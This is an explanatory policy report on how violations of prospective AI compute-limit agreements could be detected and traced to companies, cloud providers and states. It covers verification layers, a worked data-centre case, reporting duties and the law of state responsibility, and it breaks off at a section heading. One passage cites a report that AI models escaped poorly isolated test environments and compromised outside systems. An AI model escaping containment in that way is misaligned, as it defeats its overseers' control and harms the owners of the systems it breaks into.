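# Attributing violations of arms-control agreements on artificial intelligence

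## What attribution adds to detecting a violation

In arms control, attribution means establishing which actor broke a rule and, where it matters, which state is responsible for that actor. Detection only means establishing that somebody probably broke a rule. Inspectors can detect a violation without attributing it, for example when they find a forbidden object in a place that several parties use, or find the effects of a forbidden act but never its source.

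The distinction between detecting a violation and attributing it matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to discuss joint limits on it. No international agreement yet caps the size of the AI systems that a company or state may build. Such an agreement would involve a Verifier, the party or body that checks compliance, and a Prover, the party being checked. In the missile treaties of the Cold War, the Prover was a government that owned the missiles. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, often on chips rented from another company, sometimes in another country, so a Verifier that has found a violation may still not know who committed it.

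### What an agreement would limit

"Compute" is the calculation that specialised chips perform when a developer trains an AI model or runs it for users. Engineers count it in operations, meaning single additions and multiplications. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data, so the total number of operations roughly measures the size of the effort.

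Proposed agreements tend to target compute because it leaves physical traces. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them quickly and quietly, whereas tens of thousands of chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale compute use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. They argue that oversight at that scale can reach the most advanced models without intruding on smaller projects. Such oversight also gives inspectors a starting point whatever the rule. Even to check a rule about safety tests, the Verifier must first learn which models, data and code ran on the chips. But a compute limit is only a proxy for danger, and Baker and colleagues concede that proving a run stayed under a set number of operations does not show that the number was the right one.

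The same working paper, which RAND, an American research institute, circulated in July 2025 before formal peer review, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips that can log their activity. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps that intercept data passing between them, and analog sensors that record quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone. The personnel layers are the closest to ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many insiders know of the violation and how loyal they are. Violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems.

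### Five steps, followed through one case

Getting from the first suspicion to a penalty takes five steps: detecting that something is wrong, classifying the breach, attributing it, reaching a formal finding, and responding. A Verifier can complete one step and get stuck at the next, as an invented case shows.

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 operations without prior approval. A data centre in a member state holds 50,000 chips, and its operator has told the Verifier that the chips answer customers' queries. This is a declared use, meaning a use of AI chips that the Prover has reported to the Verifier. Power meters on the site then show a flat, heavy load for ninety days. Customers' queries usually rise and fall with the working day, while a training run keeps chips busy around the clock. The Verifier therefore has good reason to think the declaration is false, and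 has detected a probable violation.

Classifying the breach means deciding which rule the operator broke and how badly. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, 50,000 chips running at full speed for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds) would perform about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. Chips in training never reach that figure, because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieved 40 per cent of their peak, the run took about 1.6 × 10^26 operations and broke the limit. At 25 per cent, it took about 0.97 × 10^26 and stayed just inside. Two separate runs of forty-five days would each have stayed inside even at the higher rate. The false declaration is a breach in every case, but a much smaller one than an unapproved run. The operation count depends on the percentage of peak speed the chips achieved, and Baker and colleagues list estimating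 that percentage from a workload and its power draw among the unsolved research problems.

Now let the inspectors do better. They recover the training log, which records a single run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and nobody disputes the class of the breach. They still may not know whose run it was. The tenant rented the chips through a reseller, paid through a company that has since dissolved, and took the finished weights away. The cloud provider replies that it sells computing time and does not look at what customers do with it. (Under a reporting rule, a duty on cloud providers and host governments to report violations, that silence would itself count as evidence of complicity.)

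Even successful attribution may not lead to a formal finding, meaning a decision by a body with authority that a party has broken its obligations. A government may have intercepted messages that tie the run to a particular laboratory but refuse to show them to the other parties for fear of exposing its methods. The governing body may decide by consensus and include the accused party, which can then block a finding. The body may also lack the authority to name anyone. The chemical weapons inspectors who went to Syria from 2014, for example, were authorized to say whether such weapons had been used but not who had used them.

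Finally, a finding obliges nobody to act unless the agreement requires it, and even then the parties may fail to act. In the invented case, the members might declare the laboratory's home state non-compliant but disagree over the penalty, because the country that sells it chips does not want to lose the trade. A government that trusts its own intelligence may also cut off chip sales before any body has ruled, and third countries then have to judge whether it was responding to a violation or using one as a pretext.

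The Verifier can stop the run without identifying a culprit, because inspectors can have the operator switch the chips off. An agreement with few members and tense politics might prefer this, since a false accusation could drive an innocent party out. But in the example the tenant already has the weights and can rent chips elsewhere, so shutting the site would punish the landlord and leave the violator with the gains. Attribution also affects whether states would comply in the first place. Baker and colleagues point out that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A government that expects inspectors to find violations but never name violators has little reason for that trust. It can either overlook a breach or press for restrictions on every member, including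 the compliant ones.

A party that refuses an inspection identifies itself by refusing. Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an agreement could presume that a refusal indicates a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal itself as a procedural breach. This would spare the Verifier much of the work of classifying and attributing a violation when the Prover is a government or a known operator, but it would help little with a tenant whom nobody can find to ask for an inspection.

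### Which machine, which organisation, which state

Attribution means determining which machine or site did the work, which organisation ordered it, and which state, if any, is responsible for that organisation. The answers can point to different parties.

In the invented case, the Verifier knows the site from the beginning because its meters are in the building. If it had instead started by noticing that a company had released a model far too capable for the training it had declared, it would know the organisation but not the site. Baker and colleagues separate the task of checking that known data centres account for all their use from the task of checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A Verifier that fails at the second task may have strong evidence of a training run but not know where to send inspectors.

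The responsible organisation is harder to identify, because several were involved in the run. One company owns the building, another operates the chips, a reseller sold the computing time and a tenant used it. The list may even have to include software that acted without orders. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the news agency Report, describes how AI models got out of poorly isolated test environments in 2026 and compromised outside systems. No such incident has involved a treaty violation, but an investigator could no longer assume that a person gave the instruction.

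The responsible state can be hard to identify because the data center may be in one country, the cloud provider's headquarters in a second and the tenant's in a third. Governments already treat the user's location and the machine's as separate problems. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In an agreement between two states there are few suspects, and a run on one party's territory is fairly strong evidence against that party, although either party could rent chips in a country that never signed.

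The six layers help unevenly with these questions. Chip logs, network taps and power sensors yield evidence about machines and the work they did. To learn who ordered the work, a Verifier will usually need a whistleblower, an interview or an intercepted message. To show that a government was behind the order, it will probably need intelligence that a state is willing to share. Engineers might one day make the technical evidence very precise, but that evidence is mostly about the site. The question with the gravest consequences is which state is responsible, and answering it depends on the kind of evidence that other governments find hardest to check.

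### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to any such agreement, held their first talks on AI in September 2026. The talks took place inside their existing trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson whom Global Times quoted in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (the Trump administration's term for AI) "to exchange views on risks and benefits" in its fact sheet on the visit, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

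Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House gave no start date for the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify its use and what each side would tell the other. One government could use such a channel to ask the other about the data centre's flat power load, which might help a good deal if the cause was an accident or a misunderstanding. But the other government could decline to answer, and the arrangement sets no consequence for that. Inspection would require more openness than Trump was then offering. According to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters after the summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," saying that the United States was well ahead.

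Expectations rose a little before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was working yet, as VOA pointed out in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

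The Chinese government's account of the meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It contains nothing about inspection, reporting duties or consequences. The American details come from remarks to the press. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account has no equivalent commitment, and it is hard to see how either side would check compliance with it. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting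 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The wider summit created no verification mechanism either. It ended with a text called the Shenzhen Outlook (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026), but APEC works by non-binding commitments and could not have required members to admit inspectors. At the leaders' meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). His opposition is compatible with his promise of guardrails with Xi if he wants a bargain between the two governments that no international body supervises. Each government would then have to act as Verifier of the other.

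Other governments have asked for something closer to an inspectorate. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (press release by the Finnish president, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders urge United Nations members to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Støre compared the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (A News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

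The Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The quoted wording also covers only verification, so an institution built to that description might confirm that a data centre had exceeded a limit but have no authority to name the company or state responsible. On 13 October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body of their own design. According to Report, it would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The registry would mainly help with detection.

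## Tracing an AI violation to a company, a cloud provider or a host government

How much a Verifier learns about a culprit depends partly on how the culprit broke the rule. Baker and colleagues propose requiring organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute, mostly AI companies and cloud providers, to declare which clusters they own and what they run on them. (A cluster is a set of chips under one owner's control, and a data centre may house several.) A party can then break a compute rule in four ways: by making a false declaration, honestly declaring something the agreement forbids, running undeclared work on a cluster the Verifier knows about, or hiding a whole cluster.

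A rational violator will choose the route where the Verifier is least likely to detect the violation. If it expects the Verifier to detect the violation eventually, it also has reason to prefer the route that leaves the least evidence of who was responsible.

### Four kinds of violation

A false declaration ties the violation to whoever made the declaration. If a developer declares that it trained a model on certain data with certain code, the Verifier can re-run random segments of that training on chips it trusts. If the results differ widely from the declared ones, the declaration is probably false. When the developer owns the chips, the Verifier can attribute the violation to that company. When the chips are rented, the declaration would probably combine the provider's record of which customer had which chips with the customer's description of the work. A failed re-run contradicts the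 customer's description but doesn't show whether the provider knew. In the invented case of the flat power load, the operator could claim that it had passed on what the reseller told it. A sophisticated deception is some evidence of intent, because a wrong figure can be a clerical error but a workload that survives a partial re-run has to be designed deliberately.

When a company honestly declares something forbidden, the Verifier knows which company did it. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a developer that openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices the missing approval, and one that declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. The Verifier still does not know why the violation happened. The company may have misread the rule, or its government may have told it that it needed no approval. In that case the government is arguably the more serious violator,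 but the declaration would not show its role.

To find undeclared work on a known cluster, the Verifier estimates how much computing the chips did and subtracts what the declared work explains. Suppose a provider rents 20,000 chips in equal lots to ten customers for thirty days. The chips are busy throughout, which comes to 14.4 million chip-hours, and the customers' declared work explains 12.96 million. The missing 1.44 million could mean that one customer declared nothing, or that all ten under-reported by a tenth. A single meter for the building cannot separate these cases. Meters on each server can, provided the Verifier also has an accurate record of who rented which server, and the provider keeps that record. The evidence therefore implicates the site directly, and a customer only if the provider's records are honest. (A gap of a tenth might also be an error in the Verifier's estimate.)

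A hidden cluster can be a concealed room inside a known data centre or a separate facility. If it is a concealed room, the operator is the obvious suspect, because an innocent operator would have had to overlook the extra power and cooling. If it is a separate facility, the Verifier may know the owner or the site but not both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but the facilities it identified held only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million. It traced another 1.12 million chips to China but not to a company. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known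 owner. Even 200,000 would fill four data centres the size of the one in the invented case.

The size of a hidden cluster also affects whether the host government can credibly deny knowing about it. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could hardly claim ignorance of a site many times that size, which would need a large grid connection and building permits, but its ignorance of a much smaller one is more believable.

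### What each kind of evidence reveals about identity

Investigators of cyberattacks have a similar problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a framework for cyber operations that AI systems initiate. It separates technical attribution (whose system acted), operational attribution (who deployed it) and command attribution (who ordered the deployment), and warns that a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. The framework fits a training run imperfectly because even its technical level requires proof that a particular state had effective control of the system, whereas with rented chips the Verifier may at first know only where the chips are. But the warning applies to any evidence a Verifier might collect.

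A signed workload certificate would be the most precise technical evidence. The chip's built-in software records which code and data produced a model and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. The signature identifies the chip, and the Verifier could then look up its owner in a register of chips, but the owner may be only the cloud provider. The model could be a better lead if the certificate includes a fingerprint of the weights. If a company later offers a model with the same weights, the Verifier has connected the company to the run. The company could still claim to have bought the weights from somebody else, and a violator could change a simple fingerprint by altering the weights slightly.

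Certificates could also incriminate the wrong party. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts a chip's key can make other chips pass for it. They are concerned with faked locations, but a violator could use the same method to make its training run appear to have used someone else's hardware. Signs of tampering would not by themselves point to a government, because a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020. The pool of suspects might still be small, since one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

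Network taps would reveal much about the computation but little about the customer. One tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the Verifier would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrived. An analyst might recover code or data from these and compare them with what a known laboratory uses. A match would suggest that the laboratory was involved or that someone had stolen its code. Nobody has yet worked out how to check from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared program, and the Verifier could not read encrypted traffic between the chips unless the Prover shared the keys.

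Power records reveal the least about a violator's identity. They show that chips were busy at a certain place and time, so they mainly help investigators find the relevant entries in the provider's rental records. Power records may not even reveal the place if the violator puts the data centre inside a power plant, an evasion technique described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

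Financial records are better for identifying a customer, because somebody has to pay for the chips or the rental. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments could compare these with customs data. They also note that buyers could evade these checks by using shell companies. The tenant in the invented case similarly paid through a company that later dissolved. Investigators would then need cooperation from the country where the company was registered to trace its owners.

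Proposals for AI agreements include relatively few measures for collecting this evidence about customers. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals and found that seven include a register of chip locations. Only two require compute providers to check who their customers are, and two others include financial intelligence. One of the eight, the paper by Baker and colleagues, does mention financial audits as a supplementary check. An inspectorate built to most of these designs would know far more about where chips are than about who uses them.

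Insiders can name those responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about each kind of violation, and the list is longest for a hidden cluster. It includes construction and maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers, finance and legal staff, and the researchers who use the chips. Having so many potential witnesses partly makes up for the weak physical evidence in such cases. For every kind of violation, the list also includes the company and government officials who deliberated on it or ordered it. They are the witnesses most likely to know whether a government was behind it.

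The large number of people who work on AI projects also makes attribution easier. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a violator can keep its team small, and Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people an AI project needs.

How a Verifier collects testimony affects how well that testimony can identify who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the Verifier, so that a visit does not single anybody out. There an employee could check the employer's declarations on a screen that neither side's representative can see. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for reporting channels that can be anonymous and would void non-disclosure agreements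 that restrict protected disclosures. Anonymity makes it safer to accuse a powerful employer but harder to judge whether the accuser was in a position to know. This matters more for testimony about who gave the order than for testimony about where the chips are, because inspectors can go and look for chips.

Employees may reveal things unintentionally in interviews, for instance when their accounts conflict. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to topics that both sides agree on beforehand. If those topics cover only what ran on the chips, an inspector could not ask who ordered it. An agreement that relies on interviews for attribution therefore needs to include that question from the start.

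National intelligence agencies can in principle uncover the order to commit a violation without the accused government's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. But this evidence comes from a government with its own interest in the result.

### Two reports without a section on attribution

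The contents pages of two long reports on verifying AI agreements have no heading for attribution, and the reports' assumptions may explain why. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which governments are closely involved in the main AI projects and the likely violators are well-resourced states. They suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other, and they leave enforcement out of scope. Under those assumptions, China would be responsible for any forbidden run on its soil, which leaves little to attribute. Their proposed chip register would still help with attribution because it would record the chips' owners as well as their locations, but it would not identify a customer renting the chips.

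In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. One of their headings concerns how certain a Verifier must be of the Prover's compliance, not of who committed a violation. They assume pessimistically that developers will be able to split the training of large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. This would make attribution harder, because evidence of a single run could be scattered among several providers in several countries, and a Verifier might see the pieces without ever connecting them.

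In a table of broader challenges, Baker and colleagues ask how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government backed a corporate violation. Their answer is a few sentences long and does not depend on new technology.

### The reporting rule

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. A provider is close to its own chips and a government to its own territory, so either could reasonably be expected to notice a violation sooner than an international Verifier. A report is evidence that the reported party is complicit. If no one reports a violation and the Verifier finds it by other means, the silence is evidence against the party that should have reported it. Baker and colleagues write only that reports and silence "could indicate" complicity.

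In the hypothetical case, the operator's chips ran at full capacity for ninety days. If the operator had reported this in the second week and included its customer records, suspicion would have fallen on the tenant while it was still renting the chips. Because the operator said nothing, it becomes a suspect, and so does the host government if it knew. Treating silence as grounds for suspicion gives honest providers a reason to report early, and gives providers that would rather not examine their customers' work a reason to do so.

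The rule works only if someone other than the provider can detect violations, since otherwise no one else would know there was anything to report. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

An agreement would have to create most of these duties from scratch. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that no provider outside the European Union has a binding duty, already in force, to report serious AI incidents. Brazil's provisions are in a bill that has not passed. South Korea has a general AI law, but the law has no reporting channel, so incidents can be reported only through the country's financial supervisors. In such laws, "provider" usually means the company that supplies the AI system, so even the European duty is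 not aimed at a cloud company that only hosts somebody else's training run.

A 2024 proposal by the US Commerce Department would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who want to train large models, even if the training takes place abroad, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. The proposal had not become law when the policy database AGORA copied it in March 2025 for its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, where "KYC" stands for "know your customer". Such checks would give the Verifier a name to start from, though it could belong to a shell company.

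### How much silence proves

Suppose that 1,000 cloud providers have each hosted one violation, and that the Verifier has discovered all of these violations by its own means. Suppose too that 10 per cent of the providers are complicit and never report, while honest providers notice 80 per cent of violations and report every one they notice. The 900 honest providers then file 720 reports and miss 180 violations, so 280 providers are silent, 100 of them complicit. The probability that a silent provider is complicit is therefore 36 per cent. If honest providers notice 95 per cent of violations, they miss only 45, and the probability rises to 69 per cent.

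In general, if honest providers notice a share *n* of violations, silence multiplies the odds of complicity by 1/(1 − *n*). That is a factor of five at 80 per cent and of twenty at 95 per cent. The result depends heavily on how common complicity was to begin with:

| Complicit share of providers that hosted a violation | Honest providers notice 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
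| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% | 98% |

If providers were complicit in 10 per cent of violations, honest providers would have to notice almost 99 per cent of violations before a provider's silence made complicity 90 per cent likely. Nobody has measured either rate for real cloud providers.

The starting share of complicit providers is easy to get wrong because it covers only providers that hosted a violation, and violators presumably look for hosts that will keep quiet. If one provider in ten is complicit, but a complicit provider is five times as likely as an honest one to host a violation, the starting share is 36 per cent. If honest providers notice and report 80 per cent of the violations they host, and complicit providers report none, a host's silence raises the probability that it is complicit to 74 per cent.

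A probability of 36 per cent is a weak basis for an accusation, but it may well justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps for responding to ambiguous findings, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation of the organisation concerned. A provider's silence could trigger those steps. Most silent providers at 80 per cent are honest, but that would matter less because they would have a chance to show their records.

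### Objections and repairs

Cloud providers may report innocent customers as violators. Suppose providers monitor 1,000 customers, of whom ten are breaking the rules. If they notice 80 per cent of violators and mistakenly report 2 per cent of innocent customers, they will report eight violators and about twenty innocent customers, so only 29 per cent of the reported customers will be guilty. Penalties for failing to report violations could lower that share. If fear of penalties led providers to notice 95 per cent of violators but also to report 5 per cent of innocent customers, only 16 per cent of the reported customers would be guilty. Penalties can therefore make a provider's reports weaker evidence of guilt, even as they make its silence stronger evidence of innocence. A report should probably count for little until the Verifier has confirmed it, and the provider should have to submit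 the records behind it.

Some reports would be deliberately misleading. A provider could falsely accuse a competitor's subsidiary, or a complicit provider could report its own customer once it suspected that inspectors were close. If half of the 100 complicit providers in the first example reported their customers, only 50 of the 230 silent providers would be complicit, or 22 per cent, and the other 50 complicit providers would be among the 770 that reported and looked innocent. The Verifier could reduce complicit providers' incentive to do this by giving little credit for reports made after it begins asking questions. It could also punish reports it proves were knowingly false, although a harsh penalty would discourage honest providers from reporting doubtful cases.

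Many providers may be unable to notice violations. Some rent out bare machines and never see what runs on them. Confidential Computing, a security feature of newer chips, can encrypt a customer's work so that the provider cannot read it. A run split across many sites could look ordinary at each of them. If the rule treats all providers alike, small and technically weak ones will look complicit most often. Luo (2026) suggests a way to avoid this in a framework for state regulation of infrastructure providers. Each provider's duties would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the provider's knowledge and control, the means reasonably available to it, and its leverage over the customer. A company that only rents out rooms might have to identify its customers and preserve records, while one that schedules every job on its chips would also have to watch for suspicious workloads.

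The Verifier could also test each provider's ability to detect violations by renting chips under a false name, running a harmless imitation of a forbidden workload, and seeing whether the provider reports it. A complicit provider would probably report these tests, since it has no arrangement with the fake customer, so they would measure competence but not honesty. Competence still matters, because silence about a real violation is more suspicious from a provider that catches the tests. The Verifier would need many tests, however. A provider that reported 19 out of 20 could have a true reporting rate anywhere from about 75 per cent to more than 99 per cent. If the initial probability of complicity were 10 per cent, the probability after the provider failed to report a real violation could be anywhere from 31 to 99 per cent.

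Collusion between a provider and its host government is the hardest objection to answer. If a provider reports only to its government and the government suppresses the report, the Verifier may blame a provider that did its duty. Sending the report to the Verifier and the government at the same time prevents this. The provider may still keep silent because its government ordered it to, and requiring the government to report as well may not reveal this. If the government learns of violations only from its providers, an honest provider's oversight could also explain why neither reported.

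The government's silence is informative only if it has its own means of noticing violations. Suppose an honest government would independently notice half of them. It would then also miss the violation in 90 of the 180 cases where an honest provider missed one. If the government is protecting all 100 complicit providers, 100 of the remaining 190 cases, or 53 per cent, are collusion. If the complicit providers are acting alone, an honest government would expose half of them too. That would leave 50 complicit providers among the remaining 140, so the probability that a silent provider is complicit would stay at 36 per cent.

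The agreement could also extend the reporting duty to parties outside the host government's control, such as the chip supplier or a provider's foreign parent company. Insiders could also bypass the government and report violations themselves, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make mistreating whistleblowers a violation in itself. But few insiders will take that risk where one state controls the provider, the power grid and the courts, so the Verifier will probably have to find the cluster without local help. Attribution should then be somewhat easier, because few actors in such a country could run tens of thousands of chips for months without the government's knowledge.

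## When a state answers for a company or an AI agent

A Verifier that has traced a forbidden training run to a company must still decide whether to accuse the company's government. The international law of state responsibility sets out when an act counts as the act of a state. Under this law, a state is not responsible for what private people and companies do, even on its own territory, unless a specific exception applies.

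The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the exceptions in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat their main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. States may agree on a different rule for a particular subject, so an AI agreement could make governments answer for more than the Articles do.

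### The general rules

Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including ministries, courts, armies and local councils, whatever their rank or constitutional independence. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for their actions even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If a military laboratory carried out a forbidden training run against the cabinet's orders, the run would still be the state's act. The United States would likewise be responsible for a run by a California state department, even if federal law gave the federal government no power to stop it. Governments accepted this rule long ago and would struggle to object to it now. But it covers few of the leading AI developers, because most are private companies.

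Article 5 extends the rule to private bodies that national law has given public powers, but only while they use those powers. In the Commission's example of a railway company with its own police, the state answers when the company's officers arrest somebody, but not when the company sells a ticket. Suppose a government authorised an AI laboratory to test and license other developers' models. Knowingly licensing a forbidden model would be an act of the state, but training a forbidden model of its own would not. Governments might therefore hesitate to give companies such powers.

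Article 8 applies when a person or group acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough if it concerns the conduct that broke the rule. Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. After the Iranian revolution, a state-owned oil company seized property from an American firm, and the tribunal that heard American claims against Iran did not attribute the seizure to the state because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to order it. In other cases the same tribunal found such proof. So China would not automatically answer for a run at a state-owned cloud provider. An accuser would need evidence that officials had used the state's ownership to bring the run about.

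Under Article 11 a state answers for a private act that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held that the militants' attack was not at first an act of Iran, although Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Praise alone is not enough, so a government would not become responsible for a violation because a minister congratulated a laboratory on a forbidden model. If the defence ministry took the weights and used the model, the government very probably would be responsible. The ministry might reply that it had only taken a dangerous model into safe custody, so an agreement should specify what governments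 may do with models they confiscate.

### How much control is enough

Most disputes about a private laboratory would depend on the meaning of "control" in Article 8. The strict reading comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on US support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping them, but not for their crimes, because there was no proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed those crimes.

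In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They had to decide whether the war in Bosnia counted as international, which depended on how closely Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. Paying and equipping the force was not enough. The state also had to take part in planning and supervising its military operations, but it did not have to direct each one.

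The International Court of Justice considered both tests in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) reports that the Court applied effective control, concluded that the killings were not Serbia's acts, and held that the broader test did not apply. Cassese, who had been one of the Tadić judges, thought the Court was wrong. So did the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, who argued in a dissent (International Court of Justice, 2007) that effective control does not suit crimes that a state and an armed group commit with a common purpose.

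His argument applies quite well to AI. A government and a laboratory that both want a model above the treaty limit have a common purpose, and the government may never need to give an order. Even if it supplies cheap chips, pays half the bills and sits on the committee that plans the laboratory's research, an accuser would still have to show, under the effective control test, that officials directed the forbidden run itself, which cannot be proved from chip logs and power meters.

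The overall control test probably would not cover this government, because the Tadić judges reserved that looser test for groups with a military organisation. For anyone else they required specific instructions, or public approval afterwards. A government's lawyer could therefore accept the Tadić judgment and still deny that the laboratory's run was a state act. If negotiators want subsidies and joint planning to count towards attribution, they will have to write that into the agreement. Governments that subsidise many laboratories, as the American and Chinese governments both do in various ways, would object that this turned ordinary industrial policy into evidence of guilt.

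### The duty to prevent

A government can also break the law by failing to act. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given no warning. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, but it accepted that the injured state may rely more freely on inference because that state cannot get the direct evidence. Under a reporting rule, a host government's silence about a large data centre could support such an inference.

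According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the promise to prevent genocide creates obligations separate from the ban on committing it. The Court therefore found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, even though the genocide was not Serbia's act. The standard, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, and to do more if it has more influence over the perpetrators, but does not require it to succeed. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the killings.

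For an AI laboratory, due diligence would require a government to find out what the chips are doing, who the customers are, and whether a suspicious training run has a permit. The general duty of due diligence is probably too narrow for an AI agreement, because it protects the rights of other states. A training run that stays inside one country and harms nobody abroad may violate no such right until a treaty creates one. A treaty duty would also raise the question of how much monitoring is reasonable. A poor country with one foreign-owned data centre would object to a standard designed for the United States or China, while a rich country might complain that its better monitoring made it easier to blame.

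### Treaties that make control matter less

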